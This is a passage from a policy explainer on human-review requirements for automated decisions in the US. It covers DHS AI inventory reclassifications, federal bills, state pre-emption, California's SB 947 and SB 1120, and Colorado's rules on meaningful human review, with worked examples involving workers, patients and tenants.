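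The Hurricane Score rated immigrants with pending cases from one to five on the risk that they would abscond. DHS's AI chief wrote in 2024 that the score did not decide on detention or deportation and was "used to inform human decision-making" (Fortune, 2024). Yet DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry classed it as high-impact. I think that was the better reading, because a high score can affect how an officer sees the rest of the file. ICE retired the tool in 2026 after seven years.

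There were other cases like ELITE. In DHS's January inventory, FedScoop counted 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the software only supported a decision.

### What agencies reported after the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The answers, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely:

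- **Veterans Affairs** filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- **Labor** reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
- **State** had two high-impact uses left and gave no information about an appeal process for either.
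- **NASA** told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.
- **Energy** reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
- **Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security** had posted no updated inventories.

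Some of the reclassifications are easy to defend. An office assistant that drafts emails at a national laboratory is unlikely to decide anyone's rights. Others are harder to assess. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that when DHS finally updated its inventory in July, CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had deleted the safeguards it had previously reported. It also reports that ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. Readers of the inventory can't tell whether the tools became less risky or the department just relabelled them.

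FedScoop found almost no waivers. The Energy Department had waived an independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, but the tool did not need the waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. The scarcity of waivers may not mean that agencies were complying, since they can often avoid the requirements more easily by reclassifying a tool or calling it a pilot. A waiver removes only one requirement and must be recertified every year, while reclassification removes them all.

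Auditors have mostly examined documentation. GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes pointed out that this did not establish that any system was accurate. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An earlier audit by DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public list without formal justification. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, GAO also found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and did not make clear how agencies should audit systems that process sensitive information.

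Compliance was already weak before Trump. Langevin cites research on earlier federal AI policies in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions and found that nearly half of agencies had not published their required inventories. Staffing may now be a bigger obstacle. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight but does not provide staff to do it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts.

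### Bills that would reach private firms

Three bills would apply federal rules to private employers and lenders. They differ in where in the decision process they require a human, as the example of the 87 job applicants shows.

The No Robot Bosses Act has the strictest requirements for the decision itself. The version that Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced in 2023 would bar employers from relying exclusively on an automated system for an employment decision. An employer could use the system's output only after a person with relevant experience had independently corroborated it. The employer would also have to test the system beforehand, train the people who use it, explain its part in the decision and let the applicant take a dispute about the output to a person. A recruiter who copied the top ten names into an email would break this law, whereas in California doing so would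 only make the tool subject to the rules.

The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025, focuses on discrimination. Developers and deployers would need independent evaluations of algorithms used in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The bill would leave the Federal Trade Commission to decide when people could opt out of an algorithm in favour of a human decision-maker, and to write rules on appealing an algorithm's decision to a person.

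Senator Ron Wyden and colleagues have introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019. The bill would require large companies to assess the impact of automated systems they use in critical decisions and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment would have to cover whether people can contest a decision or opt out, but the bill would not itself entitle them to human review. It also covers systems that serve only as a basis for a person's judgment, so an employer could not avoid the assessment by having a recruiter make the final decision.

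None of the three has become law. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. All the lead sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans won both chambers in the 2024 elections, so the bills were always unlikely to pass in this Congress.

### The threat to state mandates

With no federal statute on private decisions, states have passed their own laws. Congress could override them through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

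Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and consider withholding some broadband funding from the states concerned. It criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, so a company that ignores one because of the order takes a considerable risk until a court or Congress acts.

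The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. Under the proposal, Congress would pre-empt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but states would keep their general powers to protect children and prevent fraud, and control over their own use of AI. States also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. That provision could particularly threaten human-review mandates. An employer can generally reject an applicant after glancing at her CV, without having to review the decision, but Colorado gives her a right to human review if software was involved. Courts would probably have to decide whether that burden is "undue".

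Congress has not enacted the proposal, so Colorado's Act still stands, although xAI's lawsuit has held up its enforcement.

The case for one national rule is strongest for firms that operate in several states, which already face different definitions in Colorado and California and may soon face more. Because software is easy to distribute across state lines, a developer may also build its product around the strictest state's law, which gives that state's legislators influence over people who never elected them. For a small firm, legal advice could cost more than the human reviews.

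Supporters of state rules reply that there is no national rule to replace them. If Congress overrode Colorado's Act, a rejected applicant would lose her right to human review with no federal substitute, because M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. States can also correct their mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 law. And since nobody yet knows which form of human review works best, letting states try different ones has some value.

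Much of this dispute is about what a national rule would contain. Congress could combine pre-emption with the text of the No Robot Bosses Act, which would give employers the single standard they want and applicants more protection than Colorado gives them. If Congress only blocked state laws, employers would still get a single standard, but applicants would have no protection. The inconvenience of differing state laws is a good reason for uniformity, but not for choosing pre-emption alone. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states exceed it, as it does with the minimum wage. This would protect applicants everywhere, though employers would still have to keep track of the states that went further.

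## Which decisions must a person make or confirm under US state law?

Several of the state laws that Congress might override require a person to act before a decision takes effect. Each is narrower than Colorado's Act, covering only certain decisions, such as dismissing a worker or refusing to pay for treatment. They also differ in how much the person must do. In California, an employer can dismiss someone on a software recommendation after a person has checked it against the software's own data, but a health insurer needs a clinician to consider the patient's history before it denies coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary.

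### Dismissal by software in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will ban public and private employers of any size from dismissing or disciplining workers by software alone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no other state with such a ban. The act covers any "automated decision system" (ADS), meaning a process based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a simple output, such as a score, to assist or replace human judgment in matters that materially affect people. A tool that produces ordinary productivity scores can therefore count even if it isn't sold as AI.

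The final text, which appears with its drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), sets three rules:

1. To discipline or dismiss someone, an employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS".
2. An employer that "primarily relies" on an output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". That person may use the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, work product or interviews with witnesses.
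3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

Suppose a warehouse's software records that a worker's scanner was idle for 94 minutes in one shift and recommends dismissing her. A person has to check the recommendation before the warehouse acts on it. If the reviewer learns that the scanner was broken, the warehouse has to disregard the recommendation, though it could still dismiss her on other evidence.

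The Act does not define "primarily". If her manager treats the idle time as one complaint among several, the employer owes her neither corroboration nor notice. Employers can therefore avoid these duties by giving the software less weight, much as they can under New York City's hiring law. The burden of proof makes this harder. Once an enforcer shows that the employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the Act.

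The burden-of-proof clause seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators had replaced "deactivation" nearly everywhere else. An employer might therefore argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone. But the Senate's final analysis describes the clause as covering termination, which is presumably what legislators meant.

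An employer that relied primarily on software must give the worker a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person corroborated the output, name a human contact and state that the employer may not retaliate. She can also request "a meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. In the warehouse case, this description should reveal the 94 minutes and let her explain about the scanner. But the Act gives her no right of appeal, so the employer can hear her explanation and still uphold the dismissal.

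She cannot sue under the Act either. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor must bring the case, and they can seek court orders, punitive damages and legal costs as well as a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is less than a full week's pay at California's minimum wage. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, also lists reinstatement as a remedy, and getting her job back would matter far more to a dismissed worker than the $500.

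Much will depend on how many cases the Commissioner investigates. The Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 more cases annually, or roughly one complaint in 14, would cost about $5.1 million. The forecast was for an earlier version that also covered independent contractors, so the number of complaints should be lower.

The Act exempts some systems that employers need in order to meet federal requirements on aircraft development or defence work. It also does not apply to workers whose union contract expressly waives it and provides its own protections from algorithmic management.

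### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, he agreed that employers' unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He also thought the bill's limits on customer ratings would deprive employers of a useful way to reward good work. HR Dive reported a third reason, that the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules would deal with part of the problem.

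| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer uses a system | Required | Not required |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | Not required |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |
| What the reviewer checks when the employer relies primarily on software | Other information, such as evaluations and personnel files | The system's own data or other information |
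| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No duty to discard it | The employer may not use it |

The last row shows a real gain for workers. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* pointed out that SB 7 required a reviewer to look at other information but not to overturn the result. An employer could apparently have read a worker's favorable personnel file and still dismissed her because of her score.

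The version of SB 947 that the Senate first passed in May 2026 required an investigation whenever software helped with a dismissal. Business groups complained that this applied equally whether the software informed 1% or 99% of the decision. The Assembly limited the duty to cases where the employer relied primarily on software, removed workers' right to sue and dropped a ban on using software to predict workers' behaviour.

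The Assembly also removed independent contractors from SB 947. The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, had cited Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels as contractors, as workers an app could dismiss for late deliveries. Uber and Lyft replied that Proposition 22, which California voters approved, already governs how app-based workers appeal when a company closes their accounts. The bill therefore leaves out the kind of worker that the EU's Platform Work Directive was written to protect.

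### Can a reviewer catch an error with the same data?

Until 21 August 2026, the bill required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation". Legislators then removed those words and let the reviewer use the data behind the output as corroboration. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the reviewer may now be checking the machine "using the machine's own numbers".

This kind of check would catch some mistakes. If the software had added up the idle minutes wrongly, or attributed another worker's scanner to this worker, the raw log would probably show it. But the log would not show that the scanner was broken. A reviewer who opened the log would find the same 94 idle minutes as in the recommendation, and could honestly report that the data supported it. She would have to talk to the worker or the shift supervisor to discover the fault, and the Act does not require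 her to talk to anyone.

In one of McNerney's own examples, an error in an employer's data led its system to dismiss a California software developer and lock him out of his office and workstation. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the company corrected the mistake. A reviewer might have prevented this by calling his manager, but might not have caught the error just by rereading the faulty record.

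SmarterArticles also compares the Act with Amazon's practice at a Baltimore warehouse, where the company dismissed about 300 of roughly 2,500 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles considers that power to override close to what SB 947 now requires. This understates the change, because a dismissal that supervisors can override still goes ahead if they do nothing, whereas SB 947 bars the employer from acting on the output unless someone corroborates it.

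The sponsor responded to doubts about oversight by saying that the law keeps technology under human control and prevents "abuse and mistakes" without banning useful tools. The California Federation of Labor Unions had also promised "independent corroboration", which fits the earlier drafts better than the final text. In its statement on the day of signing, the federation referred to "human oversight and corroborating data" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, acknowledged that there was "clearly still work to be done". Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center made a similar case for the package of workplace laws in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). She said employers had faced "literally no rules of the road" and called the laws a first stake in the ground.

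That is a good argument for having the Act, but it doesn't answer the objection about the data. The ban on relying "solely" on software might help, because an enforcer could argue that an employer whose only evidence came from the system had relied solely on it, even though a person had looked at that evidence. The employer would probably have the stronger argument, because the Act expressly accepts the system's data as corroboration.

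CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager "will need to review" evaluations, files, work product and interviews. The Act doesn't require this and only lists these as things the reviewer *may* use. Employers would still be wise to follow the advice, because it gives them better evidence if the Commissioner investigates. The Act also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or authority. California's privacy rules set a standard for a human reviewer's understanding and authority, but only to determine whether those rules apply.

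### Who can refuse to pay for treatment?

Health insurers had drawn complaints even when a professional signed each decision. In the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system at Cigna that matched tests and procedures against a list of approved diagnoses. When they did not match, a company doctor could sign off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The investigation reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

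At that rate, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. The figure is an average across batches, so it doesn't show that a doctor looked at each claim for a second. If the report is right, the doctors mostly did not look at individual claims. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures, that the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI.

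A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleged that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off elderly patients' care in nursing facilities against their doctors' advice, and that patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guided its staff but did not make coverage decisions. Even if the plaintiffs' figure is correct, it is not the algorithm's overall error rate, because very few patients appealed and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so.

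California responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, can determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

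Suppose a doctor requests a second week in a rehabilitation clinic for a patient recovering from a hip operation, and software predicts that most patients her age go home after seven days. The insurer can let the software approve the second week, but a clinician must review her records before the insurer can refuse it. Those records might show that she lives alone on the third floor. This reserves clinicians' time for decisions that could harm patients, although the insurer may lose money on mistaken approvals.

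SB 1120 also addresses two of Cigna's defences by covering reviews after treatment as well as before, and simple software as well as AI. It sets no minimum review time, but an insurer would struggle to show that a clinician had considered a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

California cannot easily extend the law to every health plan. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves, and it largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people at issue in the UnitedHealth case. Federal rules, however, require Medicare Advantage plans to have a suitable health professional review denials based on medical necessity.

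Other states have since passed their own versions, with different wording:

- **Texas**, in Senate Bill 815 (2025), bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read literally, "partly" might prevent a doctor from relying on a software recommendation, which would be stricter than California's rule. The law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection.
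- **Arizona**, in House Bill 2175 (2025), requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and to exercise independent medical judgment. The duty began in mid-2026. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which covers a nurse's advice as well as a computer's.
- **Nebraska**, in Legislative Bill 77 (2025), provides only that an AI-based algorithm may not be the *sole* basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. This rule has applied since January 2026.

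Arizona's rule seems best suited to preventing the practice ProPublica described, because a doctor who signs a batch of denials has not reviewed them individually. Nebraska's sole-basis rule is the weakest of the three, since an insurer could cite almost any second reason for a denial.

California has also gone beyond insurance to regulate care providers' use of AI. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979. As Tobey and colleagues describe the bill, providers cannot have AI independently perform clinical functions that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Licensed staff must also keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when they use software that supports clinical decisions. This protects their freedom to disagree with the software, but it doesn't establish how closely they must examine any particular result. According to Merchant, Newsom vetoed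 another bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. A nurse may therefore have the authority to reject a recommendation but still worry about how her employer will respond.

### Therapy, criminal cases and state agencies

In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, and it can handle administrative work such as scheduling. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

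Virginia's House Bill 1642, in force since July 2025, covers decisions from pre-trial detention to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. The judge or other official responsible must make each decision, and a human must be involved. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation as far as existing law allows. A judge can still follow a risk score. The law probably changes little in court, where judges already decide, but it could prevent a prison or probation service from automating decisions.

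Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) in December 2024. That version required continuing human review when state agencies used automated systems for benefits or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system and have the authority to change its decisions. In February 2025 the state amended the Act, turning it mainly into a law on disclosing automated employment tools and keeping a public inventory of AI. The amendment seems to have removed the general duty of human review, including for benefits decisions.

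### Decide, corroborate or be available

The laws require three different things of a person, and some require more than one.

| What the person must do | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|
| Make the decision | Denials of care in California and Arizona; criminal justice decisions in Virginia; therapeutic decisions in Illinois |
| Corroborate or approve an output | Dismissals and discipline in California, if the employer relies primarily on software; AI-drafted treatment plans in Illinois |
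| Be available to answer or step in | The contact named in a California dismissal notice; clinicians using decision-support software under AB 1979 |

Nebraska's insurance rule doesn't fit the table well because it requires a second basis for the denial but doesn't specify what any person must do. Texas restricts what the software may do and leaves the clinician's role to its other rules on insurance reviews.

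California has taken availability furthest in customer service. AB 1609, signed in September 2026, requires businesses to provide a human representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. Reaching a person is useful only if that person can do something about the problem. The contact in a dismissal notice, for example, has to provide information but needs no power to reverse the dismissal. (Colorado's right to human review after a decision goes further.)

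The difference between the first two rows would matter to the warehouse worker. If California treated her dismissal like a denial of care, a qualified person would have to consider her individual circumstances, including the broken scanner. Under SB 947, the reviewer can confirm the 94 minutes from the log without learning why the scanner was idle.

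## What can people demand after an automated decision in Colorado and California?

The warehouse worker in California will be able to ask what data the software used against her, but her employer does not have to hear an appeal. In Colorado, by contrast, people who lose a job, a home, a loan or a similar opportunity from 1 January 2027 can ask for a person to review the decision if software materially influenced it. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day, generally require a business to let people either opt out of the software beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards.

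### How Colorado replaced its first law

Colorado's earlier AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, would also have let people appeal a refusal that a high-risk AI system had helped to produce, with human review where technically feasible. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, but lawmakers replaced it first. They introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, a pace the law firm Proskauer called remarkably quick, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

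According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as well as mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and some detailed disclosures. The Act still requires notice that software is in use, an explanation after a refusal, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review.

The new Act moves much of the work of finding faults from companies to the people they reject. The 2024 Act would have required a landlord to check a tenant-screening tool for bias. Under the new one, a rejected tenant has to notice that something went wrong in her own case and ask for a review. Even if she wins, the reviewer may never look at other tenants affected by the same fault.

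The new Act weakens the right to human review by requiring it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act required review where technically feasible, and a company can nearly always find a technically feasible way for a person to read a file. The new Act also strengthens the right by defining human review, which the 2024 Act did not do.

### What makes a review meaningful?

The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" as review by someone whom the deployer designates and who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

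- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

For a tenant, primary evidence would presumably include the rent ledger and her letters to the landlord, not just a score calculated from them. The ban on defaulting to the output is stricter than the EU AI Act, which aims to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The ban is also hard to enforce in a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may have thought hard about the decision or not at all.

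In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules for the people who review automated decisions. "Whenever feasible", the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer would need enough expertise for the harm at stake, so reviewing the loss of a home would require more than reviewing a minor refusal. Training would cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the software had considered, and how to recognise when more evidence might help. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

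The independence rule resembles the one in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, but unlike *Goldberg*, it makes an exception when independent review isn't feasible. That exception would matter most at small firms. For example, a landlord who runs the business with one assistant has nobody to review his decisions except himself and a subordinate.

The draft also barred ADMT from assisting in the review. Staney reports that the rules adopted on 19 November kept a bar of this kind. Without it, a company could have a second AI system check the first and an employee approve the result. The bar may be narrower than it sounds, because the Act's definition of ADMT excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A reviewer could therefore probably use software to summarise a tenant's 60-page file, even though leaving out an important page could decide the case.

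The draft required the company to keep a record of each review, including:

- who the reviewer was, with her authority and training;
- when she did the review;
- what evidence was available to her, including anything the applicant had sent;
- whether she approved, changed or overrode the output, and why.

The time stamps would make it hard to pass off a 1.2-second review, the average ProPublica reported at Cigna, as meaningful. The written reasons that the draft required the company to send the applicant should also help, because they had to address her evidence and not merely describe how the software generally works.

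### The deadlines

The Act sets only one of the deadlines, which gives a company 30 days to explain an adverse outcome. The rules set the others, and the adopted version mostly follows the August draft.

| What the company must do | August draft | Adopted rules, according to Staney |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the adverse outcome and the software's part in it | Within 30 days of the decision | Within 30 days |
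| Answer a request for more information about the software | Immediately online or by phone; within 10 business days by mail or email | Within 15 days |
| Confirm that it has received a request for human review | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Complete the review and respond | Within 45 days of the request | Within 45 days |

Suppose a landlord decides on 4 January 2027 not to renew a tenant's lease. He has until 3 February to send the explanation. If she asks for a review on 3 February, he must confirm her request by 13 February and finish the review by 20 March, 75 days after his decision.

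She may need longer if she first has to find out what the software got wrong. The August draft gave companies up to 45 days to respond to a request for the personal data behind a decision. If the landlord took all 45 days and she then asked for a review, she might not have an answer until 4 May, and her lease could easily have ended by then. The draft therefore required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible". This may help a tenant more than any of the deadlines, because it would let her stay in the flat.

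Under the draft, a landlord would also have to give specific reasons in his first explanation, not just cite his "internal standards or policies". He would have to disclose any score on which he based the decision and name any factor that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. If the applicant asked for more, he would have to name each source of her data, including data brokers.

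A tenant can correct the facts but not the conclusions that software draws from them. The Act does not require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the landlord's records wrongly show a missed payment, she can have the record corrected but cannot simply demand a higher score. Under the draft, she could then ask him to repeat the decision with the right data. If he had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents supporting it, her word would be enough to establish that it was wrong.

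### When can a company decline a review?

The words "commercially reasonable" limit the right more than anything else in the Act. The draft listed seven factors for a company to weigh together:

- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- how much a look at the primary evidence would add;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review;
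- the availability of qualified reviewers.

A company that declined a review would have to prove with specific evidence that the review was unreasonable, and no single factor would decide the question. Suppose 12 of the 77 rejected job applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. The employer would need nine hours of a qualified person's time. A large employer would struggle to show that this is unreasonable, but a café with one manager might have a better argument.

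The last factor gives companies an incentive to cut qualified staff. A lender that has replaced all its loan officers with software could argue that it has no qualified reviewers left, while a competitor that kept its staff would have to provide reviews. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that a company can't rely on a shortage it created, but the draft did not address this.

The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable for the most serious harms, those involving "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need" such as housing. A company could rebut this presumption only by showing that the review could not change the outcome or was technically or financially impossible, not merely expensive.

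PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when companies can decline a request for human review. It is unclear whether the rules kept the presumption for basic needs, so a tenant should check the final text before relying on it. Without the presumption, a landlord would still owe reviews under the Act, but could more easily cite their cost as a reason to decline.

Some people cannot ask for a review because the Act's definition of a consequential decision excludes certain activities, such as those relating to fraud prevention technology. If a bank's fraud software flags a customer and the bank freezes her account, she may have no right to a review under the Act, even though a false alarm could leave her unable to pay her rent.

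### Two tenants and a store card

The Department of Law's draft includes three worked examples that show how much depends on what a reviewer chooses to look at.

A property company uses software to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent, based on their payments over the past two years and any violations of their rental agreements. The software rates one tenant as unlikely to pay, so the company does not renew her lease. She requests her data and finds several violations listed, with no mention that the company investigated some of them and cleared her.

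Running the software again would not help her, because it would still lack the results of the investigations. The reviewer has to read her evidence and decide whether it changes the outcome. Because she could lose her home, the draft presumed that this review was commercially reasonable.

In this version, the tenant's data are correct and show no violations or late payments, yet the software still rates the tenant as unlikely to pay. The reviewer suspects a fault and audits the system. If she finds one, the company can repair the software and repeat the decision. If the company cannot repair it, she has to consider the tenant's evidence afresh.

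The draft did not explain what should happen if the audit finds no fault. Software can run as its developer intended and still be wrong about a particular tenant, perhaps because she resembles people who paid late. A reviewer who stopped there would leave her without a home because of a prediction that everything in her own record contradicts.

A customer applies for a store's credit card at the till, and software rejects her application. She asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the card's threshold. The review ends there, and nobody has to examine the underlying evidence.

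This is defensible for a store card, since the customer can still pay another way. It is harder to reconcile with the Act, which requires a reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not to default to the output. A reviewer who checks only whether the software applied its own threshold has not assessed the customer. The best argument for the draft is that the customer offered no evidence that might have changed the result.

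The nurse from the earlier example would therefore need to word any request for review carefully if she applied for a loan in Colorado. If she just asked the bank to look again at her score of 34, the reviewer might confirm only that the system had worked. She would have a good case for a fuller review if she explained that she had recently moved to the country and attached her payslips and foreign repayment records, because the draft stated that an "atypical circumstance" would likely require the reviewer to consider additional evidence. But the reviewer, who works for or on behalf of the bank, would still decide which kind of review her case called for.

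### California: opt out or appeal

California lets each business choose between two forms of human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. The business can let people opt out of ADMT and decide their cases through an alternative process, or it can use ADMT on everyone and let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. The rules apply only where the business makes the decision without sufficient human involvement, so the alternative process will normally involve a person.

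Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. Suppose a large landlord receives 2,000 applications and its software rejects 600 of them. Staff would have to decide 200 applications if a tenth of all applicants opted out, but would have to reconsider only 60 if a tenth of the rejected applicants appealed.

The better option for an applicant depends on what she knows. An opt-out can spare her a bad score, but she has to decide before she knows how the software would rate her. By the time she appeals, she knows the decision went against her and may know why, but she has to persuade a reviewer to change it.

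Many job applicants in California have no right to an opt-out or an appeal. An employer does not have to offer either if it uses the software solely to assess people's ability to perform the job, and if the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The same exception covers admissions to schools and universities. An employer in California could thus let software reject 77 of 87 applicants by itself and owe none of them a human review, whereas in Colorado all 77 could ask for one. The employer is the first to judge whether the software works, and applicants have little means of testing that judgment.

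California's right to appeal formally includes lending decisions, but the state's privacy statute does not apply to personal information that federal financial-privacy law covers. This excludes many loan applications, so a borrower rejected by her bank may not have that right.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | A prominent public notice is enough | A fuller notice that covers how the software works, the part people play and what happens if someone opts out |
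| Human involvement | Review on request after an adverse outcome | An opt-out or an appeal, as the business chooses |
| Main limit | Review must be commercially reasonable | No opt-out or appeal for qualifying hiring and admissions tools |
| Information about the decision | Sent automatically after an adverse outcome, with more on request | On request, including the output and how the business used it |
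| Correcting data | Part of the Act, but scores and predictions are exempt | A general privacy right, outside the ADMT rules |

California does more for people before a decision, because the notice explains how the software works while they can still go elsewhere. Colorado does more afterwards by giving rejected applicants an explanation without their having to ask. This matters because people who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to ask about it.

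### Objections from both sides

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade group for consumer lenders, thought Colorado's Act was too broad. It warned in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that the Act went far beyond California's rules and the GDPR and could cover routine processes that federal credit and privacy laws already govern.

AFSA is right about which decisions the Act covers. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, while Colorado's Act can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. But a European bank that uses the contract or consent exception to refuse someone by software alone can't deny human intervention on the grounds that it is commercially unreasonable. The Act also overlaps less with federal law than it appears to, because lenders can use a federal notice of refusal instead of a separate state notice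 if it contains the required information. The main thing the Act adds to the federal credit statutes is a right to human review.

In its letter to the Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the lenders' group AFSA welcomed Colorado response times that match California's ten and 45 days. A company that works in both states can therefore use one timetable for its reviews.

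At the hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about having too little time to prepare and about possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Attorney General adopted the rules only 43 days before they were due to take effect. In his comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication, a grace period or, failing that, staged deadlines with human review among the first duties to apply. He also asked the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs.

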